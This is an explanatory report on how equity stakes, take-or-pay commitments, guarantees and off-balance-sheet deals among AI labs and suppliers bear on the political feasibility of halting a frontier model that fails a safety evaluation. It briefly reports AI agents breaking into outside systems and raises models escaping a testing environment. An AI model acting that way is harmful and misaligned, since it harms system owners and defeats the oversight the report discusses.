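# Financial ties among AI firms and the political feasibility of halting a frontier model

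## What a deployment halt is and why financial ties might prevent one

The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence depend on one another for money as well as technology. AI labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Labs, chipmakers and cloud companies own shares in one another, pay one another in advance for chips and computing capacity, and in some cases guarantee one another's debts. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, these ties might prevent a lab or a government from holding it back, because so many other firms would need it to sell.

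Suppose a lab tests a finished model before release and finds that it can break into a power grid's control software, and that its safeguards don't block requests to do so. The model has failed its evaluation, meaning that it exceeds a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The lab had planned to start selling access the following month. It has promised a cloud company several billion dollars a year for computing capacity, even if the capacity goes unused, and expected to pay with revenue from the new model. The cloud company has borrowed against that promise to buy chips, and the chipmaker owns part of the lab. If the lab holds the model back, all three companies stand to lose money. Someone would still have to decide to stop the release, and keep it stopped as the losses grow.

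### Kinds of halt

A deployment halt means withholding a model from users, restricting their access to it or withdrawing it on safety grounds. A training pause means stopping or postponing the training of a model. It need not affect products already on sale, so the lab loses little income at first, although it still owes money for any computing capacity it has reserved. A deployment halt directly reduces sales, so labs' ability to pause training is only weak evidence that they can halt deployment.

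The cost of a halt also depends on whether customers already use the model. A lab that holds back a new model loses expected income but still earns money from its older ones. Withdrawing a model cuts the lab's existing income and breaks the products that customers have built on it. Financial ties are therefore more likely to prevent a withdrawal, which is also the more urgent kind of halt for safety because the public is already exposed to the model.

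Halts also differ in who decides. A lab can lift a voluntary halt whenever it likes, whereas an ordered one lasts until the authority relents or a court intervenes. Real cases can fall in between. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 approved customers at the Trump administration's request. OpenAI complied even though it said the model did not cross its own risk threshold and no published law obliged it to accept the request.

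### Who can halt a model

A lab can keep its own model off the market without anyone's permission. Its safety framework guides that decision by describing which test results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. Regulation is converging on the adoption and publication of such frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. But the lab usually runs the tests, interprets the results and bears the cost of acting on them.

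Outside checks on that judgement are new. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments gives an auditor the power to stop a release.

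Contracts affect what a lab owes when a model is halted more than they affect the right to halt it. A lab that withdraws a model may owe refunds to customers who paid ahead, or notice to a cloud company that resells the model. The cloud company's terms may also allow it to stop hosting the model.

Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, are the one US government instrument that has already taken models off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline to comply. However, export controls serve national security, and a failed evaluation does not trigger them automatically, so officials have to choose to apply them.

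The other federal instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so failing a test on biological weapons would not make a model covered.

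Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit scheme without statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, and that the courts would quickly frustrate any attempt. Two think tanks nevertheless concluded that a licensing system exists in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress described the framework as voluntary "in name only" after the June export controls. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto involuntary regime of licensing and preapproval.

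The administration rejects that description. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", in a report republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cited an unnamed person who expected future rollouts to require explicit government approval of each partner. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, as Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out, the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October. Because the arrangement is informal, officials can restrict a model within days, without a statute or a hearing, but they can drop the restriction just as quickly if the cost becomes awkward.

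EU law is more explicit. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). This power has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed 9 billion euros.

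The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers of these models, is meant to escalate in steps. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then request measures. Before taking any of these steps, it treats technical dialogue with the provider as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter without any withdrawal. An official who wanted to avoid the cost of a recall could therefore do so within the rules.

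So far the Commission has used only the milder of these measures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described this threat as new. By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Civil society groups were urging it to use the full range of measures, up to removal from the market.

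Two limits may partly explain this caution. Christoph found that the AI Office had too few staff for its task, and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The law is also uncertain before a model's release, when a failed evaluation would often occur. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Recall and withdrawal are remedies for products on the market, so they are less suited to a model that a lab has tested but not yet released.

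Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the government clearer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

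The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI labs and let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it could restrict training as well as release. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes an earlier bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu and backed by both parties, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

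### Four ideas from finance

The argument that financial ties could prevent the use of these powers relies on four ideas from the study of banking crises. A town with one large factory can illustrate all four.

Contagion is the spread of losses from one firm to others. If a factory closes, the café across the road loses its lunch trade and misses its rent, and the landlord then falls behind on a bank loan. Neither the café nor the landlord did anything wrong. Losses can spread through contracts and debts, as in this example, or through shared ownership or falling prices, such as a drop in house prices across the town.

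A firm is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect officials to prevent it. For example, a town council may lend money to a struggling factory, even if it dislikes the owner, because a third of the town works there. A fairly small firm can also qualify if enough others depend on it, because the harm its collapse would do to them matters more than its size.

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule against a firm that has broken it. For example, a safety inspector might find a faulty boiler in a factory and let the owner keep operating for another six months, despite knowing that the law calls for closure. Forbearance is harder to detect than a bailout because it needs no public money or vote, and the public may never hear of it.

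Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when one expects others to bear the loss. Once the owner has seen the council lend and the inspector wait, he has less reason to replace the boiler. A lab that expected similar treatment would have less reason to delay a release for safety work, and its lenders would have less reason to ask about its test results.

### The argument as a chain

Applied to frontier models, the claim that financial ties prevent a halt has four links:

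1. A halt cuts the lab's income, or the future income that its investors and lenders are counting on.
2. The loss spreads to other firms through shares, debts, contracts and falling prices.
3. The spread is large enough to alarm officials, lenders or company boards.
4. They therefore block, shorten or avoid the halt.

The argument fails in a given case if any one link fails. The first link is weak if the lab's older models keep selling. The second depends on who holds the lab's promises to pay and how much they have borrowed against them. The third depends on whether the firms that take the loss can absorb it, since a cloud company with other profitable businesses can write off a sum that would bankrupt a smaller one.

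The fourth link assumes that a deployment halt would threaten the lab's survival, or that investors would react as though it did. This assumption tends to be easy to miss in the banking comparison. Officials rescue a too-big-to-fail firm to keep it alive, but a deployment halt removes one product, and the lab may well survive unless its finances are so stretched that it can't withstand the loss. Financial ties also don't explain an early end to a halt if officials lift it because they fear falling behind China.

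The chain can also operate before any halt. A board that expects the third link may set its danger threshold higher, order fewer tests or describe a bad result as borderline. There would then be no halt on record, and nobody outside the lab could tell whether the model was safe or the board had avoided the decision. The claim is therefore hard to test on public evidence, because outsiders can see completed halts but few of the avoided ones.

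### Degrees of "impossible"

Taken literally, "impossible" means that any halt would be blocked, so a model that failed its evaluation would still go on sale. A single completed halt would disprove that as a general rule, but weaker versions of the claim could still be true. Financial pressure might delay a halt, leaving a model already in use available for weeks while executives and officials negotiate. It might shorten a halt, so that the model returns before the lab has fixed the fault. Or it might limit the halt to the general public, while the largest customers keep their access.

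In the mildest case, the halt goes ahead in full but is expensive. Carmakers and drug companies also lose money on recalls, so cost alone is not an obstacle specific to AI. The intermediate cases matter most for safety, because a halt that is too short or too narrow can look like a success while leaving the danger in place. The harm from a delay depends on the fault. Two more weeks on sale may matter little if a model gives poor medical advice, but a great deal if it can attack a power grid.

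People who judge this chain differently take one of three positions. The first is that all four links hold and the money at stake has already made any significant halt politically impossible. The second is that a halt remains possible, and that other pressures, such as rivalry with China and competition between labs, do more than financial ties to determine whether it happens and how long it lasts. People who take the third position dispute the first link's premise that a halt is bad for the industry's funders, and argue that investors may gain from one.

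## Who owns, funds and owes whom in the AI industry

A halt can alarm officials only if enough firms have money at stake in the model, so the terms of their deals matter as much as the sums. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, later made similar deals with Anthropic, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026). Chipmakers have since joined in, and the deals have become more complex.

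The companies now use six main instruments: equity stakes, prepayments, take-or-pay commitments, warrants, guarantees and off-balance-sheet vehicles. A halt would directly change few of these. In most cases the lab would still owe the same money but have less income to pay it.

### Equity stakes

A supplier that buys shares in a customer usually gets its money back only by selling them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, owns shares in many of the companies that use its products, including OpenAI and SpaceX. On 26 July 2026 it had about $99 billion of stakes in its customers on its books, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, a regularly updated map of AI deals. Nvidia's total revenue for that quarter was $96.2 billion.

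Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 16 November that large cloud companies and makers of graphics chips had together invested more than $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). One company's holdings can nearly match this figure for the whole group, probably because Barr counted money invested, whereas a book value can also include gains in the share price. He added that the stakes were a small part of these suppliers' balance sheets but essential funding for the smaller companies that received the money.

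Anthropic has several such shareholders. Amazon bought $8 billion of its convertible notes, debt that turns into shares, between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists these deals.

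If Anthropic held back a model, it would owe these shareholders nothing, but their shares might lose value. The International Monetary Fund uses the term "wrong-way risk" for a supplier's stake losing value just when its sales to the same customer are in doubt. Money that a supplier has promised but not yet paid is more exposed to a halt. If Amazon's milestones depend on Anthropic's sales, for example, a halt could delay some of the $20 billion.

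A supplier that owns shares in an AI company doesn't necessarily have a say in whether the company halts a model. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Amazon therefore could not vote down a halt at Anthropic, but it could still apply pressure as a supplier and a source of future funding.

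### Prepayments

A customer that prepays for chips or computing capacity gives the supplier money it can use to build, and takes the risk that it won't need what it bought. If a lab has prepaid for capacity and then holds back a model, it owes nothing more for that capacity, but it gets no money back unless the contract provides for a refund.

Prepayments are hard to add up from published figures. The Fed's November count of the industry's obligations covers leases, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, but not prepayments, because money a company has already paid is no longer an obligation.

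A lab's customers can also pay in advance. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), at the end of June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales that it had not yet delivered. Such a total normally includes money already received and money that customers have agreed to pay. Anthropic might have to refund some of it if it withdrew a model, but normally not if it held back a model it had never sold.

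### Take-or-pay commitments

A take-or-pay commitment requires the buyer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic has disclosed the clearest figures. Its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about $70.7 billion is due in the year from 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

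Anthropic is to pay Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft at least $389.9 billion of this for cloud capacity. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, the Amazon deal is worth more than $100 billion over ten years and the SpaceX deal up to $45 billion by May 2029. SpaceX also develops its own frontier models, which makes it both a competitor and a creditor of Anthropic.

Kahn found that Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its customers use its models. But about 80 percent of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic withdrew a popular model, its income could fall within days while its computing bill stayed the same. The company has tried to reduce this risk by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year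 contracts with minimum spending.

However, the total overstates the immediate danger. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October and its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. With no revenue, that cash would last roughly 18 months, because commitments rise after the first year to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. This estimate excludes salaries, other costs and any money raised by selling shares to the public. Holding back one new model would remove only part of Anthropic's income, so the company looks able to survive a halt of several months.

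The capacity would also remain useful during a deployment halt, because most of Anthropic's research could continue. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A training pause would leave much more of the capacity idle.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company plans for weak demand by choosing commitments it could still meet in a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Growth would be higher than that in about nine cases out of ten. Not all contracts are rigid, since Cape Fear Advisors found one, with Anthropic as the customer, that can end on ninety days' notice.

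### Warrants for customers

In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. The industry uses the electrical power that chips need, in gigawatts, as a rough measure of computing capacity. The warrant rewards OpenAI for buying AMD's chips, so it works like a discount paid in shares.

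Holding back a model would not cancel OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares. But if OpenAI lost income and installed fewer AMD chips, it would earn fewer of the shares, and AMD would lose sales. The warrant therefore gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying chips during a halt. It gives OpenAI only an indirect reason to release the model early, because OpenAI needs money to pay for the chips.

### Guarantees of leases and loans

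Young companies often can't borrow cheaply on their own credit. A larger company can help by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses, and it pays only if the borrower defaults.

The largest known example concerns a data centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease computing capacity. On 17 August 2026 Nvidia disclosed guarantees of up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nvidia takes on potential $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI’s Ohio data centre*, stressed that this was a conditional ceiling and that Nvidia was not paying the money at that point. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reported that Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which will be OpenAI's landlord. Nvidia is thus OpenAI's supplier, shareholder and guarantor, as well as an investor in its landlord.

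Francis says Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's rent, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reported that it guaranteed the value of the data centres, not the rent. Under the arrangement Dina describes, called a residual-value guarantee, the guarantor pays the difference if an asset is later worth less than an agreed sum.

The distinction affects how soon a halt could cost Nvidia money. A rent guarantee could do so as soon as OpenAI missed a payment. If Dina is right, Nvidia would lose money only if OpenAI stopped paying and the buildings then proved to be worth less than the guaranteed amount. If OpenAI could keep paying during a halt, the guarantee would not be triggered.

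Other companies make similar promises. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that Meta has given a $28 billion residual-value guarantee and records no liability for it. Chipmakers can also guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers pledge as collateral. Those chips have a useful life of only about four to six years, so the guaranteed asset may lose value quickly even without a halt.

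Nvidia has shown some caution about how much financial risk it takes on. It considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for the Ohio project before settling on the smaller amount (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Later in August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies. Nvidia had not confirmed how many deals were affected (Holloway, 2026, *Nvidia Pauses Some Revenue-Sharing Deals With AI Cloud Firms*).

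### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

A company can also obtain equipment without borrowing the money itself. Financiers set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows to buy the equipment and leases it to the first company. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts and may not appear as debt in the first company's.

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's custom chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the vehicle would reportedly sell three classes of notes, worth about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, and Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, would support the value of the safer classes. Cape Fear Advisors later put the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, with Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion.

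Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to pay its lenders. If Anthropic held back a model, it would still owe the rent, and the lenders would be unaffected as long as it paid. If it stopped paying, the vehicle could try to lease or sell the chips to someone else. Broadcom would bear much of any shortfall on the debt it guarantees, but holders of the riskiest notes would not have that protection.

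Outsiders find these arrangements hard to follow. The details of this vehicle are spread across the filings of four other companies. Cape Fear Advisors also noted that CoreWeave disclosed a deal with Anthropic in a press release but in none of its securities filings. The deal is reportedly worth $6.8 billion. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a younger company that rents out AI chips and relies heavily on debt.

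### One loop from investment to revenue

The deal that Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced on 18 November 2025 shows how these ties can form a circle. It has four steps:

1. Microsoft promises to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Part of this money arrives in Anthropic's funding round of February 2026.
2. Anthropic commits to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
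3. As Microsoft supplies the capacity, it records Anthropic's payments as revenue.
4. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia to run its data centres, and Nvidia records those purchases as revenue.

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer who then spends money with that supplier. Accounting rules make this look attractive. When Microsoft invests in a customer, the investment counts as an asset and doesn't reduce Microsoft's profit, and the money the customer spends with Microsoft counts as sales. An investor who looks only at revenue can't tell how much of it began as the supplier's own money.

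The two investors promised at most $15 billion, which is half of Anthropic's $30 billion commitment, so Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued that such deals are not circular because a small investment leads to much larger purchases. His argument fits these numbers, but it doesn't show that the purchases would happen without the investment. Barr thought that start-ups eventually need paying customers to replace the money from their suppliers, and Anthropic already has many.

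The telecoms boom of the 1990s shows what happens when those customers don't appear. The equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent buyers the money for their products, booked the sales as revenue, and later wrote off the loans.

A deployment halt would not immediately break the Azure loop. Anthropic would still owe Microsoft, and would keep paying as long as it had cash. Nvidia has already been paid for the chips in Microsoft's data centres. Nvidia would lose revenue later if Microsoft expected less demand and ordered fewer chips.

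### The largest ties

The table below lists the largest ties with published figures. The amounts can't be added together, because some are parts of others and a guarantee may cover the same data centre as a lease.

| Tie | Amount | Status | If a lab holds back a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | Signed | Anthropic still owes the money, some of it even for unused capacity | EconoTimes |
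| Part of that total: cloud capacity from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft | At least $389.9 billion | Signed | Anthropic owes much of it regardless of use | Kahn |
| Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centres | Up to $105 billion | Signed, conditional | Nvidia pays nothing unless the guaranteed value falls short | Nordqvist |
| Nvidia's stakes in its customers | About $99 billion | Completed | The shares may lose value | Francis |
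| Debt of the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic | About $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion | Outstanding | Anthropic still owes rent | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic's Azure commitment to Microsoft | $30 billion | Announced commitment | Anthropic's commitment remains | AllMind |
| Amazon's 2026 investment in Anthropic | $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion | The larger part depends on milestones | Later payments may slip | AllMind |
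| Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | Partly paid by February 2026 | Shares already bought may lose value | AllMind |

Headlines often give much larger figures because they include letters of intent, which state what companies plan to do and usually let either side withdraw. Reports in July 2026 described $600 billion in financing from Nvidia for OpenAI, but the contract signed in August was the $105 billion guarantee. DW put OpenAI's deals with companies such as Microsoft and AMD at close to $1 trillion, but that total may also include non-binding plans.

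A halt would leave most signed contracts in force, but a supplier that lost confidence in a lab could drop an unsigned plan without breaking any promise. Signed contracts therefore understate the exposure of labs that still need to raise money. OpenAI may be one of these labs, since by early November it had received $11 billion of a funding round originally planned at $30 billion.

### What the central banks measured

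The Federal Reserve examined data-centre financing in detail for the first time in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. It looked at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Besides their ordinary debt, they had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual-value guarantees. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that none of these commitments appears as debt on the companies' balance sheets.

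The $3 trillion is a maximum, not a forecast of losses. The Fed added up future payments without discounting them, so a dollar due in fifteen years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. The companies will also receive buildings, electricity and computing capacity in return for much of the money, and they may never have to pay out on the guarantees. The Fed therefore warned against comparing the total directly with the companies' recorded debt of roughly $800 billion.

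The Fed's total leaves out most of what OpenAI and Anthropic owe, including Anthropic's $900.9 billion, because neither lab is among the seven. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft expect to receive much of that sum as income, but they have also made large commitments of their own to supply the capacity.

Ordinary borrowing is also growing fast. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The Fed put the largest US banks' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion but still described the banking system as sound. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), this includes lending to large technology firms and utilities as well as to data-centre developers, so only part of it depends on frontier models. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders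 hold the riskier debt.

Officials were less certain about who would bear a loss. Barr said of the financing that "it is hard to know where risk resides", and warned that this could make a sell-off worse. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 10 November that one reason is that smaller companies use larger companies' promises as collateral for loans, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). If a developer borrows against Microsoft's promise to rent a building, for example, its lender depends mainly on Microsoft's credit. A halt at a lab would matter little to that lender, but far more to one whose building had a lab as its only tenant.

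The Bank of England warned in late November that the scale and breadth of AI financing made the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It estimated that hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Fed put the equivalent share at about 31 percent, partly because it counted a wider range of borrowers and compared them only with other non-financial companies. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), an October bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had described a growing reliance on long-term debt and off-balance-sheet deals.

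In September and October, 87 percent of the 23 market participants the Fed surveyed named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring. Barr was less concerned about direct losses, because debt still paid for a limited part of the boom and the largest banks had plenty of capital. He worried more that hedge funds with large debts might have to sell assets quickly if prices fell. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that he saw no systemic risk to the industry from its interdependence.

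These officials were concerned that AI might earn less than investors expect, which would hurt every company in the industry at once. They were not describing a safety halt. Holding back one lab's model would be a smaller shock unless investors took it as a sign that other models would be held back too.

### Contract terms that a halt would trigger

A lab could negotiate contracts that reduce its payments while a model is off the market for safety reasons. The reported terms of Anthropic's computing commitments, the Ohio guarantee and the chip-leasing vehicle include no such clause, and none that would require faster repayment after a failed evaluation. Private or redacted contracts may contain either kind of clause.

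Many commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from doing what it promised. Such a clause would probably not help a lab that chose to withhold a model, since that choice would not prevent it from paying its suppliers. A government order would give the lab a better argument, but a limited one, because it could still use the computing capacity for research or for its other models.

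Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, or warnings to potential investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists several that bear on a halt. Anthropic warns that its models could take harmful actions without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development for safety unless the rest of the industry did the same. That position concerns the overall pace of development and does not rule out holding back a model that fails an evaluation.

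Shareholders would have limited grounds to object if Anthropic held back a frontier model. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people affected by its conduct. But this duty does not reduce what Anthropic owes to Amazon, Google or the owners of its leased chips, who could insist on payment during a halt.

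## The case that the money has made a halt impossible

Anthropic's suppliers cannot vote down a halt, but people who think the money has made one impossible expect politicians to prevent it. They argue that so much economic growth, share value and household saving now depends on AI that no elected government would risk losing them for a safety decision.

### Slowing AI means slowing the economy

Andy Hall's *AI's TACO Trade* (2026) comes closest to stating this position outright. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, published it in June, days after US export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. "TACO" stands for "Trump Always Chickens Out". When one of Trump's decisions makes share prices fall, some traders buy because they expect him to reverse it.

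Hall starts with how much the US economy depends on AI. The largest AI and technology companies produced 53 percent of the S&P 500's gains in 2025. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.49 percentage points of the 1.6 percent annualized GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. The investment figure overstates AI's role because it includes software and research unrelated to AI, as well as imported equipment, which GDP excludes.

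Companies are building data centres because they expect demand for AI to keep growing, and better models drive much of that growth. On this argument, holding models back would threaten the construction boom, and with it economic growth and share prices. Hall expects the administration to "fight like hell to keep the economy ripping", and thinks that if Democrats won Congress, they would also fear being blamed for a crash. He concludes that the country may be heading towards "an impossible political bind".

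Hall's evidence is that investors barely reacted when Fable went offline. Shares in Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon, which all have large deals with Anthropic, rose in the first full trading session afterwards. By contrast, Nvidia's shares fell 16 percent in January 2025, when a cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek raised doubts about the need for so many chips. In mid-June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the odds of Fable returning before 1 July at about 58 percent. Hall suggests that investors now expect the president to back down, so they don't sell.

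Hall admits he can't prove this. The whole market was rising that day on news of a deal between the US and Iran. Investors may also have thought that Anthropic's customers would switch to OpenAI, in which case halting one lab's model would do the economy little harm. Hall calls that possibility risky to rely on, because Anthropic has so many ties to other companies.

The argument also relies on falling share prices to make the president retreat, but if investors are so confident of a retreat that prices stay up, he is under less pressure to make one. Calm markets in June are therefore weak evidence that a halt can't last. Hall leaves open a middle ground, in which investors reward careful measures against cyber risks as long as AI development continues at a reasonable pace.

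### Household savings

Voters may care about an AI slump even if they own no AI shares directly. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June, the day before Fable went offline. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), she said that roughly 60 percent of Americans hold stock and that seven technology companies make up about a third of the market, so those companies' fortunes affect index funds, retirement accounts and pensions.

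Savers are also exposed through lending. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania, for example, have invested in a $7 billion fund run by the investment firm Blue Owl, which has financed a Meta data centre in Louisiana. West cited an estimate that a collapse of the AI boom could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. She added that even a $1 trillion drop in share values might cut consumer spending by about $35 billion.

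These figures describe a general collapse, a far larger event than the halt of one model. West also draws the opposite political conclusion from Hall. She wants Congress to investigate the industry's finances and stop a bailout that she calls "arguably already underway". Her examples include federal land for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. AI Now Institute's *What’s the real cost of chasing AGI?* calls "too big to fail" a myth that the institute wants to challenge. Its evidence helps explain why politicians might avoid a halt, but the institute does not argue that they have no choice.

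### How a lab makes itself indispensable

A company can also encourage the belief that the state can't let it fail. In late 2025, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from this belief even if the government never bails it out. AI companies need favourable treatment on copyright, electricity and building permits, and politicians find it harder to withdraw that treatment if they fear a crash. Investors and foreign governments are also more willing to sign deals with a company they expect the state to protect.

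Leicht traces the impression to three sources. OpenAI's success has become linked to a stock market rally that the president takes political pride in. Its deals give other companies and governments a reason to lobby for its survival. Finally, AI is becoming a basic input for the economy and a strategic resource, and OpenAI has made itself nearly synonymous with the industry. An official who cares only about American AI in general might therefore still find it hard to let OpenAI fail.

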